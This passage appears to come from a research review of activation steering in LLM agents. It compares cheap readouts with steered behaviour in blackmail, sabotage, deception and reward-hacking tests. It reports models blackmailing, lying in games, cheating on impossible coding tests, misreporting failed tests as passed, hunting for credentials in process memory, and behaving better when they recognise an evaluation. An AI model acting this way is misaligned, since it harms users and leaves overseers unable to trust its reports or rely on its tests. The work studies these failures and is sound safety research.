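The vectors' names also didn't reliably describe their effects. Yap concludes that all five mainly shift the same tendency to act instead of asking. Part of this pattern comes from the scoring. Yap counts a run as autonomous if the agent never asks the user anything, so an agent that does nothing also counts as autonomous. The persistence and risk vectors raised this autonomy score more than the autonomy vector did, probably because they often stopped the agent from using tools. In the best condition for the risk vector, 70% of runs contained no tool call, compared with 38% without steering.

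The scoring can't explain everything, because the autonomy, tool-use and deference vectors also increased the number of actions. The kinds of action the model took differed between vectors. With the autonomy vector, 48% of tool calls ran code, which the unsteered model never did, while 88% of calls with the tool-use vector were web searches. Three vectors with similar question counts would therefore pose quite different risks.

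The effects varied with strength in ways that a test at a single strength would miss. The autonomy vector slightly increased the number of questions at strength 1, although this could be chance, then nearly eliminated them at strength 2. At strength 5 the agent stopped using tools. The tool-use vector first made runs without a tool call more common (58% at strength 2), then less common (26% at strength 3). An S-shaped curve of the kind Pinto fitted would describe these results poorly.

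Yap also varied when the vector was active. Steering only while the model wrote had no clear effect, whereas steering only while it read the prompt gave an effect size of 0.61, compared with 1.01 for steering throughout. In Pinto's test on Qwen2.5-7B, however, copying the steered activations from the prompt into an otherwise unsteered run had no clear effect, so the steering apparently had to continue after the prompt. The models' designs may explain the disagreement, because three-quarters of the layers in Yap's model carry information forward through a form of memory that differs from ordinary attention. A likelihood measured at the end of the prompt could capture most of the effect if the vector acts mainly while the model reads the prompt, but could miss much of it if the vector has to act throughout the reply.

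Yap used trait vectors in all 35 conditions and ran no random-direction control. Some of the weaker effects may therefore come from general disruption to the model rather than from the trait, especially where the agent just did less.

### From the first decision to later turns

*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether a better first decision leads to better results later. The benchmark gives a model a request and a set of tools. The model should call a tool if it has everything it needs, ask for any missing information, or make no call if no tool fits. In the last two cases, the user supplies the information or the right tool becomes available later in the conversation, and the model should then make the call.

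The first-decision score is the share of cases in which the model chooses correctly and responds appropriately. The follow-up score also requires a successful call in the next turn. A separate test uses 600 longer conversations, in which the model's tool calls run in a simulated environment and earlier actions affect later ones. The researchers built their vectors from one set of single-turn examples and used the same vectors in both tests.

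These are the results for Qwen3-8B. Contrastive activation addition uses the standard difference of averages. PCA uses the main direction of variation in the activations, and LAT uses the main direction of variation in the differences between paired examples. The linear probe uses a classifier's direction, and ITI steers selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens.

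| Method | First decision | Follow-up | Longer conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 32.0% | 13.0% | 8.3% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 40.5% | 24.5% | 9.5% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 41.3% | 18.3% | 10.0% |
| PCA | 42.0% | 16.3% | 9.5% |
| LAT | 40.3% | 18.0% | 10.5% |
| Linear probe | 41.0% | 17.5% | 9.8% |
| ITI | 32.8% | 14.3% | 8.2% |

PCA has the best first-decision score, 1.5 points above a written instruction, but on follow-up it scores more than eight points below the instruction. The first-decision lead could easily be chance, but the follow-up gap is much larger, and a test of first decisions alone would not have shown it.

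One possible reason is that the correct action changes between turns, from holding back to calling the tool. A fixed vector that makes the model hold back may continue to do so once the tool is available, whereas the model can adapt how it interprets a written instruction. Cai and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The first decision is also a weak guide to which steering method works best. In each of the three models, first-decision scores have a rank correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 with follow-up scores and 0.1 to 0.4 with scores from the longer conversations. Each correlation covers only five or six methods, many of them nearly tied, so the true correlation might be stronger.

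Always guessing that the longer-conversation score would rise would have predicted its direction slightly better than the first-decision score did. The longer-conversation score rose in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and steering method, while the two scores moved in the same direction in 14.

Steering can also improve success in the longer conversations while barely changing the first-decision score. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the linear probe's vector raised success from 3% to 7% (from 18 to 42 of the 600 conversations), although the first-decision score was 25.8%, compared with 25.7% without steering. Gemma-2-9B-it succeeded in only three conversations without steering and seven with the best methods, too few to show whether a better first decision helps a model that can rarely finish the task.

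## Blackmail, sabotage and deception: steering with emotion, grader and deception directions

The previous comparisons mostly involved harmless actions, such as calling a tool or asking the user a question. Developers worry more about agents that blackmail people, destroy files or lie, and several groups have steered models in scenarios where they can do these things. Many of these groups used a direction for something other than the behaviour itself, such as an emotion or the expectation that a script will grade the answer. The words such a direction makes more likely do not mention the behaviour, so researchers have to guess how the two are connected to predict the effect of steering.

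### Emotion vectors: words, preferences and blackmail

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, measured the same vectors in several ways. To make each vector, they had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, averaged its activations over each emotion's stories, and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed the main directions in which activations vary in emotionally neutral text.

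The logit lens gave sensible word lists. These are some of the words at the two ends for four of the vectors:

| Vector | Words it favours | Words it disfavours |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate | desperate, urgent, bankrupt | pleased, amusing, enjoying |
| Calm | relax, thought, enjoyed | desperate, swear words |
| Angry | anger, rage, fury | exciting, adventure |
| Nervous | nervous, anxiety | enjoyed, celebrating, proud |

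For the second readout, the researchers listed 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people, and asked the model which of two it would prefer, (A) or (B). They compared the logits of the two letters for all 4,032 ordered pairs and converted the results into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. They then added one emotion vector at a time to the tokens describing half of the activities, scaled to half the usual size of the activations. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303.

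On the usual Elo scale, the odds that the model prefers one activity to another depend on the difference between their ratings $R$:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = 10^{(R_1 - R_2)/400}$$

A gain of 212 points therefore takes an evenly matched activity from 50% to 77%, and a loss of 303 points takes it to 15%. These are large effects. Before steering, the researchers had measured how closely each vector's activation on an activity correlated with that activity's score. Across 35 vectors, this correlation predicted the effect of steering at $r = 0.85$, and it is easier to measure than the effect itself. However, as in many of the forecasting studies, the predictor and the outcome were closely related because both came from the same activities and the same two-option question.

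Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, describes what the vectors did in agent tests. The researchers tested blackmail by running the Alex scenario, in which the compromising information is an executive's affair, on an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5. That version blackmailed in 22% of runs across a set of similar scenarios. The released version rarely does so.

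Adding the "desperate" direction made blackmail more common, and adding the "calm" direction made it less common. Subtracting the "calm" direction produced some extreme replies, including "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL."

Steering toward "angry" increased blackmail at moderate strength. At high strength, the model instead revealed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. A judge that counts only threats would record less blackmail, although the executive might well be worse off.

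Subtracting "nervous" also increased blackmail. Anthropic's tentative explanation is that nervousness had been making the model hesitate.

### More cheating without the emotional words

The researchers also tested the vectors on coding tasks that the model could not complete honestly. In one, Claude had to add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time limit. All the test lists shared a mathematical property, so the model could pass with a shortcut that would fail on other lists. Steering with the "desperate" vector increased cheating, and steering with the "calm" vector reduced it. Later experiments on coding agents compare desperation with simple task failure as causes of cheating.

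Subtracting the "calm" vector led to cheating with emotional outbursts, such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating by about as much, but in some runs the reasoning contained no emotional language and looked composed and methodical. The words that the vector makes more likely therefore did not reliably predict even the words in the transcript. Anyone who searched those transcripts for "urgent" or "desperate" would have wrongly concluded that the vector wasn't working.

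The preference scores are also hard to apply to an agent. In the preference test, the researchers added the vector to some activities and not to others. An agent deciding between blackmail and an honest email considers both in the same stretch of text. If the vector is active throughout, it may make both options more attractive and leave the choice between them unchanged. The +212 for "blissful" therefore doesn't show whether an agent steered with that vector would be more or less likely to blackmail someone.

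### Positive emotions and destructive actions

Anthropic published a *System Card* (2026), a report on capabilities and safety, alongside Claude Mythos Preview. It describes steering experiments on an earlier version of the model. That version sometimes took destructive actions during coding sessions, such as overwriting another developer's work or changing a live database when the user had only asked a diagnostic question.

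Researchers at Anthropic collected real sessions in which an agent had taken a destructive action, cut each transcript just before that action, and let the steered model continue from there. The experiment therefore measures one decision by the agent in a realistic context. It does not show whether an agent steered from the start would have ended up in the same situation.

Vectors for positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed", made destructive actions more common. Vectors for negative emotions, such as frustration and paranoia, made them less common, as did vectors for the traits "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical". Positive emotions seem to have increased destructive actions by making the model less likely to write out its reasoning before acting. Written reasoning generally made such actions less likely, apparently by drawing attention to the risks.

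Anthropic reports each effect as the rate with the vector added minus the rate with it subtracted, so any disruption that is equal in both directions cancels out. The card does not describe a random-direction control for this experiment, but some supporting evidence comes from unsteered sessions, where positive emotion vectors were more active before destructive actions than before harmless pauses to think in similar transcripts.

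### Could anyone have predicted the sign from the words?

Predicting these effects from the words the vectors favour would have been difficult. Anthropic calls the emotional effects "somewhat unexpected", even though its researchers knew far more about the vectors than which words they favour. The Sonnet 4.5 results would have suggested the wrong prediction, because "calm" reduced both blackmail and cheating in that model. The two experiments don't contradict each other, since they used different models and tested different behaviours, but they show that the name of an emotion is a poor guide to how steering with it will change behaviour.

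The words for "calm" include "relax" and "enjoyed", which could describe an agent that does not panic under pressure or one that does not bother to check what it is about to delete. The words for "nervous" are also ambiguous, because anxiety might make an agent act rashly or hesitate.

The rule that unpleasant emotions lead to bad behaviour gives the right sign for "desperate" and "calm" in Sonnet 4.5, but fails for "nervous". It also fails for both the positive and the negative emotions in Mythos Preview. Those failures fit better with another rule, that an emotion reduces harm if it makes the model stop and think. But this rule was proposed after the results were known, and the word lists do not show which emotions make a model stop and think.

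The role of deliberation suggests a better measure that takes only one pass over each transcript. At a saved decision point, a researcher could compare the probability that the model starts a block of reasoning with the probability that it goes straight to a tool call. But nobody would have known to measure this without the agent experiment, and it may not work for other behaviours. In Anthropic's blackmail example, activation of the "desperate" vector peaked while the model was reasoning its way toward blackmail, so more deliberation would not necessarily have helped.

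### Adding and subtracting with the same result

Most cheap readouts assume that adding a vector and subtracting it have opposite effects. The simplest estimate from the theory section does so too.

The Mythos Preview card describes a clear exception from a coding session. A user asked the model to submit a signed change, but the model lacked the necessary credentials. It searched the file system for them and eventually tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. A sparse autoencoder feature that the researchers labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active at several points.

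Amplifying the feature made the model search for credentials less often, because it was more likely to flag the task as unsafe and refuse. Subtracting the feature also made the model search less often, because it no longer considered searching and tried to do the task by ordinary means. A readout that changes sign with the vector predicts opposite effects, so it must be wrong in one of these two cases.

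The detailed results cover one session, but Anthropic saw a related pattern in other settings, where moderate amplification of such features made misbehaviour more common and refusals took over at higher strengths. Anthropic suggests that these features represent both the forbidden action and disapproval of it. Weak steering might make the action salient, while strong steering might make the disapproval salient too. If so, a readout taken at one strength could predict the wrong direction of change in behaviour at another, even while the model still writes coherently.

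### Blackmail in an open model

*Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, a case study on the forum LessWrong, tested a similar idea on Gemma 3 12B, with controls that let readers judge the results more closely. The author ran the model repeatedly on one version of the blackmail scenario, and it blackmailed the executive in about two-thirds of the runs.

A linear classifier trained on about 180 examples could distinguish runs that were heading for blackmail from those that weren't, but only at the end of the model's reasoning (AUROC 0.74). It could not do so reliably at the point where the model first noticed that it had leverage. Esakkiraja and colleagues, by contrast, could predict before a model began reasoning whether it would call a tool. How early a decision can be predicted may therefore depend on what the decision is.

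Subtracting the decision direction lowered the blackmail rate from 67% to between 53% and 60% at the three layers the author tried, which is within the margin of error. In an earlier version of the test, the subtraction had seemed to reduce blackmail, but a random vector of the same size reduced it just as much. When the author then removed the direction from all 48 layers, blackmail fell to zero, but every reply was gibberish.

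An emotional direction worked better. The author built it from 20 pairs of sentences, where each pair described the same situation once in a desperate way and once in a calm way, and added it at layer 16.

| Steering | Blackmail | Coherent replies |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, strength 2 | 0% | 73% |
| Calm, strength 1 | 13% | 100% |
| None | 67% | 100% |
| Desperate, strength 1 | 80% | 80% |
| Desperate, strength 2 | 0% | 7% |
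| Four random directions, strength 2 | 0% | 0% |

Each condition had only 15 to 20 runs. If there were 15, calm steering at strength 1 reduced blackmail from ten runs to two, which is unlikely to be chance ($p \approx 0.008$). Desperate steering added two cases, which could easily be chance. Its effect may be larger than that suggests, because a fifth of the replies under desperate steering were incoherent, and if none of those counted as blackmail, all the coherent replies did.

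Steering with the random directions produced no coherent replies, so this control cannot show how often a disturbed but still coherent model would blackmail. It does show that the calm direction damages the model much less than a random direction of the same size. The author notes that there was no random control at strength 1, where the calm direction gave its cleanest result.

The author is about 85% confident that the decision is readable, and equally confident that the decision direction does not steer it. The author is about 80% confident that the emotional steering effect is real, but only about 50% confident that emotion explains it. One reason for doubt is that the emotion and decision directions overlap heavily, with a cosine of about 0.75. If effects added up, subtracting the decision direction should have produced a good part of the calming effect. But the author applied the two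 directions at different layers and scales, so it is unclear whether the remaining difference in direction matters or only the layer and scale.

A classifier that can identify a decision from a model's activations may not provide a direction that controls it. This one could identify the decision from activations collected in unsteered runs, but steering along its direction did not control the decision, although someone might reasonably have expected it to. Liu and Sreedhar found the same gap between reading and steering in a reasoning model's biased answers.

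### Telling the model who will grade its answer

Another experiment from 2026 used a direction with no obvious emotional content. The researchers built 270 pairs of prompts for Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model. One prompt in each pair stated that a script would check the answer, and the other stated that a person would read and rate it. The researchers added the average difference between the activations at every token.

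In two scenarios, one involving murder and the other leaked documents, steering toward the script made the harmful action more common and steering toward the human grader made it less common. In the blackmail scenario, the only effect was a slight improvement from steering toward the script. In a set of text adventure games, steering toward the script led to more killing and pursuit of power but less deception and manipulation.

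The researchers had accidentally left the solutions to 100 programming tasks in the projects' version history. The agent looked there in 6 attempts when they steered toward the human grader, 11 without steering and 15 when they steered toward the script. The trend fits the other results, but with so few cases it could be due to chance.

This experiment includes the most direct test of a word list as a forecast. The J-lens listed code formatting and words about computers, robots and automation on the script side, and words such as "thoughtful", "insightful" and "warmly" on the human side. The researchers gave these lists to Claude Fable 5.1 and asked it to predict the steering results. It did no better than when they gave it a description of the prompt pairs instead. With either kind of information, it failed to predict the results for blackmail and for deception in the games. The word lists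 described the vector, but they added nothing to what a reader could infer from how the researchers had built it.

The researchers built a related vector by contrasting prompts that mentioned a human grader with prompts that mentioned no grader. Steering toward the human grader reduced misconduct in the agent scenarios, but steering away from it did not increase misconduct. This asymmetry may have been predictable from the J-lens, because the words it listed for the direction away from the human grader were common Chinese tokens with no clear theme. We can't tell from one example whether an unreadable word list generally goes with a weak effect.

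It is also unclear what the original vector represents. The prompts differed in who would grade the answer, but also in what the grader would reward: matching a correct answer in one case and overall quality in the other. In a quick follow-up, another researcher separated the two and added a random vector as a control. These are the rates of harmful behaviour at a strength of 0.3, first for steering toward the human side and then toward the script side (the sign of the random vector is arbitrary):

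| Vector | Murder scenario | Leaking scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% / 84% | 34% / 92% |
| Who grades | 32% / 74% | 82% / 90% |
| What the grader rewards | 22% / 92% | 38% / 92% |
| Random | 54% / 36% | 94% / 48% |

Most of the effect on leaking seems to come from what the grader rewards, so calling this a "grader" direction could be misleading. More worryingly, reversing the sign of the random vector changed the leaking rate by 46 percentage points, compared with 58 for the original vector. At a strength of 0.1, both changed it by 16 points. The murder results look more specific to the original vector, which had a much larger effect than the random one. But a single random vector is a weak control, and only a larger set would show how much an arbitrary direction typically changes behaviour in each scenario.

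### Reducing awareness of being tested

A model may behave well in a safety test because it recognises the test. Researchers can check this by subtracting a direction for test awareness and repeating the evaluation. Anthropic did this with an early version of Mythos Preview, using three separate vectors for recognising a test, expecting to be monitored and behaving differently when observed.

The controls were better matched than random numbers because researchers built them the same way as the steering directions, but from pairs of sentences unrelated to safety, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. The researchers kept the steering strength at 0.1, roughly the highest level at which unusual outputs remained negligible.

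All three test-related vectors made the model mention testing less often and misbehave somewhat more in simulated conversations and tasks. The clearest change was that the model cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it. Deception rose only slightly, with no transcript scoring above 4 out of 10. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less than unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6. The increase in misbehaviour is consistent with test awareness having restrained the model, but it is modest.

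The effect on deception and omissions was slightly larger with Claude Opus 4.7, though Anthropic still considered it modest. When it released Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, Anthropic wrote that evaluation awareness had so far shown "only modest behavioral effects".

A weak steering effect can also mean that the vector is weak. *Model organisms* are models trained to show a trait so that researchers can study it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies one whose tendency to write a particular marker depends on whether the prompt looks like an evaluation. Telling the model in its instructions that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker. The steering vectors worked less well than these instructions, even though the behaviour was clearly sensitive to test awareness. The modest results from Claude models may therefore understate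 how much their behaviour depends on recognising a test.

Researchers also have trouble measuring test awareness from activations. Anthropic compared two methods on Mythos Preview. One used a vector built from prompts with and without an explicit statement that the situation was a test, and the other used a second model trained to describe activations in words. The two methods agreed only weakly, so forecasts based on them might differ even before anyone steers the model.

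Even an accurate reading that a model thinks it is being tested would not show whether this makes its behaviour better or worse. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes cases in which decoded activations suggested that an early version of the model thought it was being tested, although it never mentioned this. In some cases it behaved well, while in others it apparently regarded the environment as fake and took an unauthorised action. Most of these transcripts came from a set that monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so they cannot show how common each pattern is. Anthropic did not steer the model in this analysis, so it remains unclear whether the awareness caused either kind of behaviour.

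### Features labelled "deception"

Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, often with help from a language model. They can then use the label to make a quick prediction about behaviour, such as that suppressing a "deception" feature should make a model lie less.

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested whether models lie in a game of hidden roles. The model receives a prewritten history of five rounds and learns that it secretly leads one faction. In the sixth round, the other players demand to know which side it is on. If it tells the truth, it will probably lose, but it might win by lying. All 38 models in their results lied at least once.

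For the steering test, the researchers renamed the factions Snails and Slugs to avoid political associations. They adjusted more than 100 hand-picked features in Llama 3.3 70B, most of them with labels related to deception, lying or concealment. The model was secretly the Slug leader, and it still claimed to be a Snail whether the researchers set the feature for "tactical deception and misdirection methods" to its minimum or its maximum. By contrast, suppressing a "bananas" feature with the same method stopped the model from mentioning bananas.

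A vector can suppress mentions of bananas by suppressing the closely related words that those mentions require. A lie need not contain any words about deception, which helps explain the failure. "I am a Snail" is a lie only if the prompt gave the model a different role. A vector that always makes "Snail" less likely would therefore make a player with another role more honest and a player who is a Snail less honest.

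Another explanation is that the labels describe the texts that activate a feature, and Arad and colleagues had already found that these texts can be a poor guide to what the feature does when amplified. DeLeeuw and colleagues did not select features by their effect on the output, so their experiment does not rule out a feature or direction that controls lying.

There were a few exceptions. Suppressing three features together sometimes prevented lying but badly damaged the text. Amplifying a feature for "articles and linking words in formal declarations" made the model confess in the style of a public apology, an effect that would have been hard to predict from the label. Only one feature, for people falling for tricks, could make the model lie in response to prompts it otherwise answered honestly.

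DeLeeuw and colleagues had no research budget for computing, ran few trials and describe their findings as preliminary. Their prompt also told the model to play ruthlessly and care only about winning. Lying in a game under that instruction may depend less on an internal representation of deception than lying to a user would. The result is good evidence that labels shouldn't be trusted without further tests, but weaker evidence about deception outside games.

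Features with different labels can also have similar effects when used for steering, so a label may not identify the cause. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) steered OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20b with features related to sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and with features related to scheming. Both kinds increased evaluation awareness by similar amounts. Someone who had tested only the scheming features might have concluded that the effect was specific to scheming.

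### The predictions and results together

The table compares the behaviour expected from each quick readout with what happened. Only the grader experiment reports forecasts made from a readout before steering, so most of the expected directions are what a reader would plausibly infer from the words, the label or earlier results. An empty readout cell means the study reported no quick readout for that vector.

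| Intervention | Cheap readout | Expected direction | Observed direction | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add "desperate" (Sonnet 4.5) | Favours "urgent", "bankrupt" | More blackmail and cheating | More of both | Other emotions |
| Add "calm" (Sonnet 4.5) | Favours "relax" | Less blackmail and cheating | Less of both | Vector also subtracted |
| Add "angry" (Sonnet 4.5) | Favours "rage", "fury" | More blackmail | More, then public exposure instead | Several strengths |
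| Subtract "nervous" (Sonnet 4.5) | Disfavours "anxiety" | Unclear | More blackmail | Other emotions |
| Add "peaceful" or "relaxed" (Mythos Preview) | | Fewer destructive actions | More | Vectors also subtracted; unsteered sessions |
| Amplify "unsafe and risky code" (Mythos Preview) | Feature label | More searching for credentials | Less, and also less when subtracted | Several strengths |
| Subtract the decision direction (Gemma 3 12B) | Classifier, AUROC 0.74 | Less blackmail | No clear change | Random vectors; coherence |
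| Add "calm" (Gemma 3 12B) | | Less blackmail | Less | Random vectors at double strength; coherence |
| Steer toward a grading script (Qwen3.6-27B) | J-lens words about code and machines | Unclear | More violence and leaking, less deception in games | One random vector, in a follow-up |
| Subtract test awareness (Mythos Preview) | | More misconduct | Slightly more | Vectors from unrelated sentences |
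| Suppress "deception" features (Llama 3.3 70B) | Feature labels | Less lying | No reliable change | "Bananas" feature |

The table does not give a reliable success rate for low-compute readouts, because researchers are more likely to publish a vector with a striking or surprising effect, and several rows come from the same model. A fair estimate would need a set of vectors chosen in advance, with a prediction recorded for each before any agent runs.

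## Reward hacking by coding agents: directions for failure, cheating and declining to cheat

Cheating on coding tasks is easier to score than blackmail or deception, and researchers have compared more kinds of vector on it in full agent runs than on any other behaviour. Anthropic's emotion study found that a "desperate" vector made Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheat more. Later teams steered open models with directions for failure, for cheating and for declining to cheat, and one team trained a vector directly on the likelihoods of predetermined sentences.

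### A direction for a task that is going badly

People cheat more when they are falling short of a goal, and Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suspected that models might do the same. They derived a direction, which they call task badness, from short stories about tasks going well or badly. Each of three models wrote stories on 50 topics, from fixing a memory leak to tuning an old piano. The stories contained no cheating, and the instructions forbade mentioning feelings or stating how the work was going.

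Under the logit lens, this direction in Qwen3.6-27B favours Chinese words for "attempt", "unable" and "can only", along with "worse" and a sad-face emoticon. The opposite direction favours words for "no error", "no problem" and "finished". A desperation direction built for comparison favours "despair", "panic" and "helpless".

The task-badness words aren't enough to predict how steering will affect cheating. An agent less inclined to think "unable" might keep working honestly, but it might also be less willing to admit that the task is impossible, which is the honest alternative to cheating. The prediction that subtracting the direction would reduce cheating came from human psychology.

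A second simple check used one sentence, which told the model that its fix had failed for the Nth time and that the test run had taken M seconds. The activations moved along the direction as N rose, levelling off at about ten failures. Raising M did not have the same effect, so the direction reflects failure and not just large numbers.

It also changes during real runs. In Qwen's cheating runs on *ImpossibleBench*, the reading rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the activations' length over the ten turns before the first edit to a test file, then fell to 0.8% after the cheat, close to its level on solvable tasks. In runs without cheating, it rose by only 0.2 percentage points over the turns matching those before the cheat.

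However, no particular level triggers a cheat. In 73% of the runs without cheating, the reading at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated. The rise within a run better distinguished runs with cheating from runs without it, with an AUROC of 0.77.

### The dose curve

The researchers then steered Qwen on two impossible tasks, one where it almost always cheated and one where it cheated in 41% of runs.

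| Strength | Cheating, first task | Odds of cheating, first task | Cheating, second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.25 | | | 87% |
| +0.125 | | | 75% |
| 0 | 97% | 32 | 41% |
| −0.125 | 83% | 4.9 | |
| −0.25 | 39% | 0.64 | |
| −0.375 | 10% | 0.11 | |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0 | |

On the first task, each of the first three steps down in strength divides the odds of cheating by roughly six to eight. This is close to the theory section's simplest estimate, in which the log-odds shift in proportion to the strength, even though these odds are for a whole run rather than one word. We may therefore be able to use results at a few well-chosen strengths to predict results at the others. The second task fits less well, since the first step up multiplies the odds by about four and the next by only about two.

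At steering strengths up to 0.25 in either direction, Qwen recognised that the tests were impossible to satisfy, but steering changed how long it kept trying honest fixes. Unsteered runs that cheated did so at a median of turn 45. At −0.25, the runs that still cheated did so at a median of turn 62, and the others kept submitting honest fixes until they reached the submission limit. At +0.25, the agent noticed the contradiction just as often but gave up on honest fixes sooner, in one case reasoning that "there's literally no other way to make it pass".

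Persistence therefore reduced cheating here, because the agent used its limited submissions on honest attempts. This is the opposite of what happens in the invented example in the theory section. With a higher submission limit, some of these runs might have ended in cheating, so the 39% may depend on the limit as well as the vector.

### A cheating rate of zero from a broken agent

At a strength of −0.5, the observed cheating rate was 0%, but in 13 of 20 runs the agent repeatedly reported that the test had passed just after being told that it had failed. In one reply it cited the letter F in the test output, which marks a failure, as confirmation of a pass. The cheating rate alone doesn't reveal this problem, because 0% is close to the rate of about 2% that would have resulted if the odds had kept falling at the same pace.

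The damage had started earlier. In runs without cheating, the agent pointed out the contradictory tests in 99% of its replies to a rejection at −0.25, 54% at −0.375 and 10% at −0.5. The lowest cheating rate from a working agent is therefore 39%, not 10% or 0%.

The usual checks would have missed most of this. At −0.5 the agent solved the solvable version of the task in 20 of 20 runs, but that version would not reveal a tendency to believe that the test has passed, because on a solvable task the belief is correct. Scores fell by 5.8 points on school mathematics problems and 3.7 points on a test of academic knowledge, and instruction following held steady.

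Subtracting the direction pushes the model toward "no error", "no problem" and "finished". In hindsight, these words were a clue to the failure, because the agent kept reporting roughly the same thing when it was steered too strongly. This fits the result of Taimeskhanov and colleagues that a model's output approaches the vector's word list as the steering strength grows. Here the word list described the agent's behaviour better under excessive steering than under moderate steering.

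### Desperation, difficulty and mood

To find out what in the direction mattered, Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues subtracted other directions at the same strength, −0.25, on the first task. They also split task badness into two perpendicular parts, a "mood" part that 53 emotion directions can together reproduce and a "task" part that is the remainder. They rescaled each part to full length before using it.

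| Direction subtracted | Cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Random | About the same |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task is impossible | 80% |
| Task is hard but progressing | 77% |
| Task part of task badness | 70% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |
| Mood part of task badness | 33% |

Subtracting the nostalgia direction reduced cheating by 14 points, although nostalgia has no obvious connection to programming. Subtracting the impossibility direction reduced cheating only slightly more, so little of its effect may be specific to impossible tasks. Subtracting task badness clearly reduced cheating more than subtracting desperation, but the two were nearly tied when added on the second task, at 87% and 83%, so a ranking based on subtraction would not have held for addition.

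The split gives one reason why a word list can mislead. The task part makes up 66% of the vector's squared length, and the words the vector favours mostly describe the state of the work. But the mood part, which makes up the other 34%, affected cheating much more when both parts were scaled to the same length. The logit lens reflects how much of each part a vector contains, which may not match how strongly the agent responds to that part.

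### The same direction in two other models

The researchers rebuilt the direction in GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B. In both models, it rose with the number of failures but not with the number of seconds, so it passed the same quick check as in Qwen. Its relation to cheating was less consistent.

They gave GPT-OSS programming problems that have honest solutions, along with a function that returns the answer and an instruction not to use that function. Subtracting the task badness vector cut cheating from 18.7% of runs to 11.1% at a strength of −0.05 and to 4.0% at −0.10. Adding it had no clear effect. One of two random vectors did not change the cheating rate, but the other cut it to 1 run in 146. That second vector also tripled the length of the output and raised honest solutions to 60%, apparently because the model reasoned for longer before acting. The reduction therefore did not count as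 specific to task badness under a rule they had preregistered.

This random vector reduced cheating by making the agent more successful, so a check for a drop in task success would not have flagged it. It also shows that a result can depend heavily on which random vector the researchers draw.

On *ImpossibleBench*, subtracting the direction in Gemma reduced cheating from 42% to 31% at a strength of −0.06 and to 20% at −0.12. Adding it at +0.06 raised cheating to 56%. Random directions had no significant effect. On CheatBench, where the agent writes a business document and can copy a competitor's, subtracting the direction at −0.06 barely changed cheating, from 35% to 32%.

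Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues' explanation is that the CheatBench instructions never clearly forbid opening the competitor's file, so the model may not regard it as cheating. That is plausible, but they did not test CheatBench at −0.12, the only strength that produced a clear reduction on *ImpossibleBench*. With 100 runs per condition, they could also have missed an effect of ten points. If the difference between the benchmarks is real, no one could have predicted it from a word list, because the vector and its words were the same in both tests.

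The researchers' effective interventions were about ten times as large as the natural rise along the direction before a cheat, so ordinary variation along it probably explains only part of ordinary cheating.

### Vectors trained on set sentences

Meek and colleagues ran the closest test of whether likelihoods predict agent behaviour, comparing three ways of building a vector for Qwen3.5-27B. One, the average-based vector, contrasts sentences that plan a cheat with sentences that decline one. For another, the rule-citation vector, they added written rules against cheating to the prompt, collected the sentences in which the model cited those rules, and subtracted the average for the rest of its reasoning.

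They built the third kind by adjusting the vector until it changed the likelihoods of set sentences. The procedure was:

1. Find 108 sentences in past agent runs in which the model commits to a cheat.
2. For each, keep the latest user message and the model's reasoning in that turn, up to the point where the sentence begins.
3. Write six honest alternatives, such as "I should not cheat here", each followed by a promise to submit an honest attempt if the task is impossible.
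4. Adjust the vector $v$ until the honest sentences become likelier at that point and the cheating sentence less likely.

For a sentence $y$ after a text $x$, the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}^{+} = -\sum_k \log p_v(y_k \mid x, y_{<k}), \qquad \mathcal{L}^{-} = -\sum_k \log\left(1 - p_v(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})\right)$$

The first applies to honest sentences and the second to cheating ones. A sentence no longer contributes to training once its loss falls below 5. At a loss of 5, the model would write an honest sentence word for word about 0.7% of the time. For a sentence of 20 tokens, this requires an average probability of about 78% per token.

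Besides adding the vectors at every reasoning token, Meek and colleagues applied them selectively. Capping acts only when the activations point further along $v$ than a threshold $\tau$, and moves them back to it:

$$h' = h - \max(0,\; v \cdot h - \tau)\,v$$

With a threshold of −8, activations at −3 drop to −8, while activations at −10 don't change. A floor instead raises activations below a threshold.

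### Results in long agent runs

Each condition had 60 runs on impossible tasks and 60 on the original, solvable versions to check programming ability. The ranges below cover all strengths or thresholds tested. "Honest" means the run ended with an honest submission; some runs ended with neither a cheat nor a submission.

| Intervention | Words it pushes toward | Cheated | Honest | Solved originals |
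|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Average-based, added | "confirm", "correct" (away from "trick", "disguise") | 0–3% | 77–88% | 70–77% |
| Average-based, capped | The same | 0–10% | 67–85% | 72–77% |
| Rule-citation, added | "compliance", "refuse" | 3% | 80–83% | 68–72% |
| Rule-citation, floor | The same | 10–22% | 50–62% | 73–82% |
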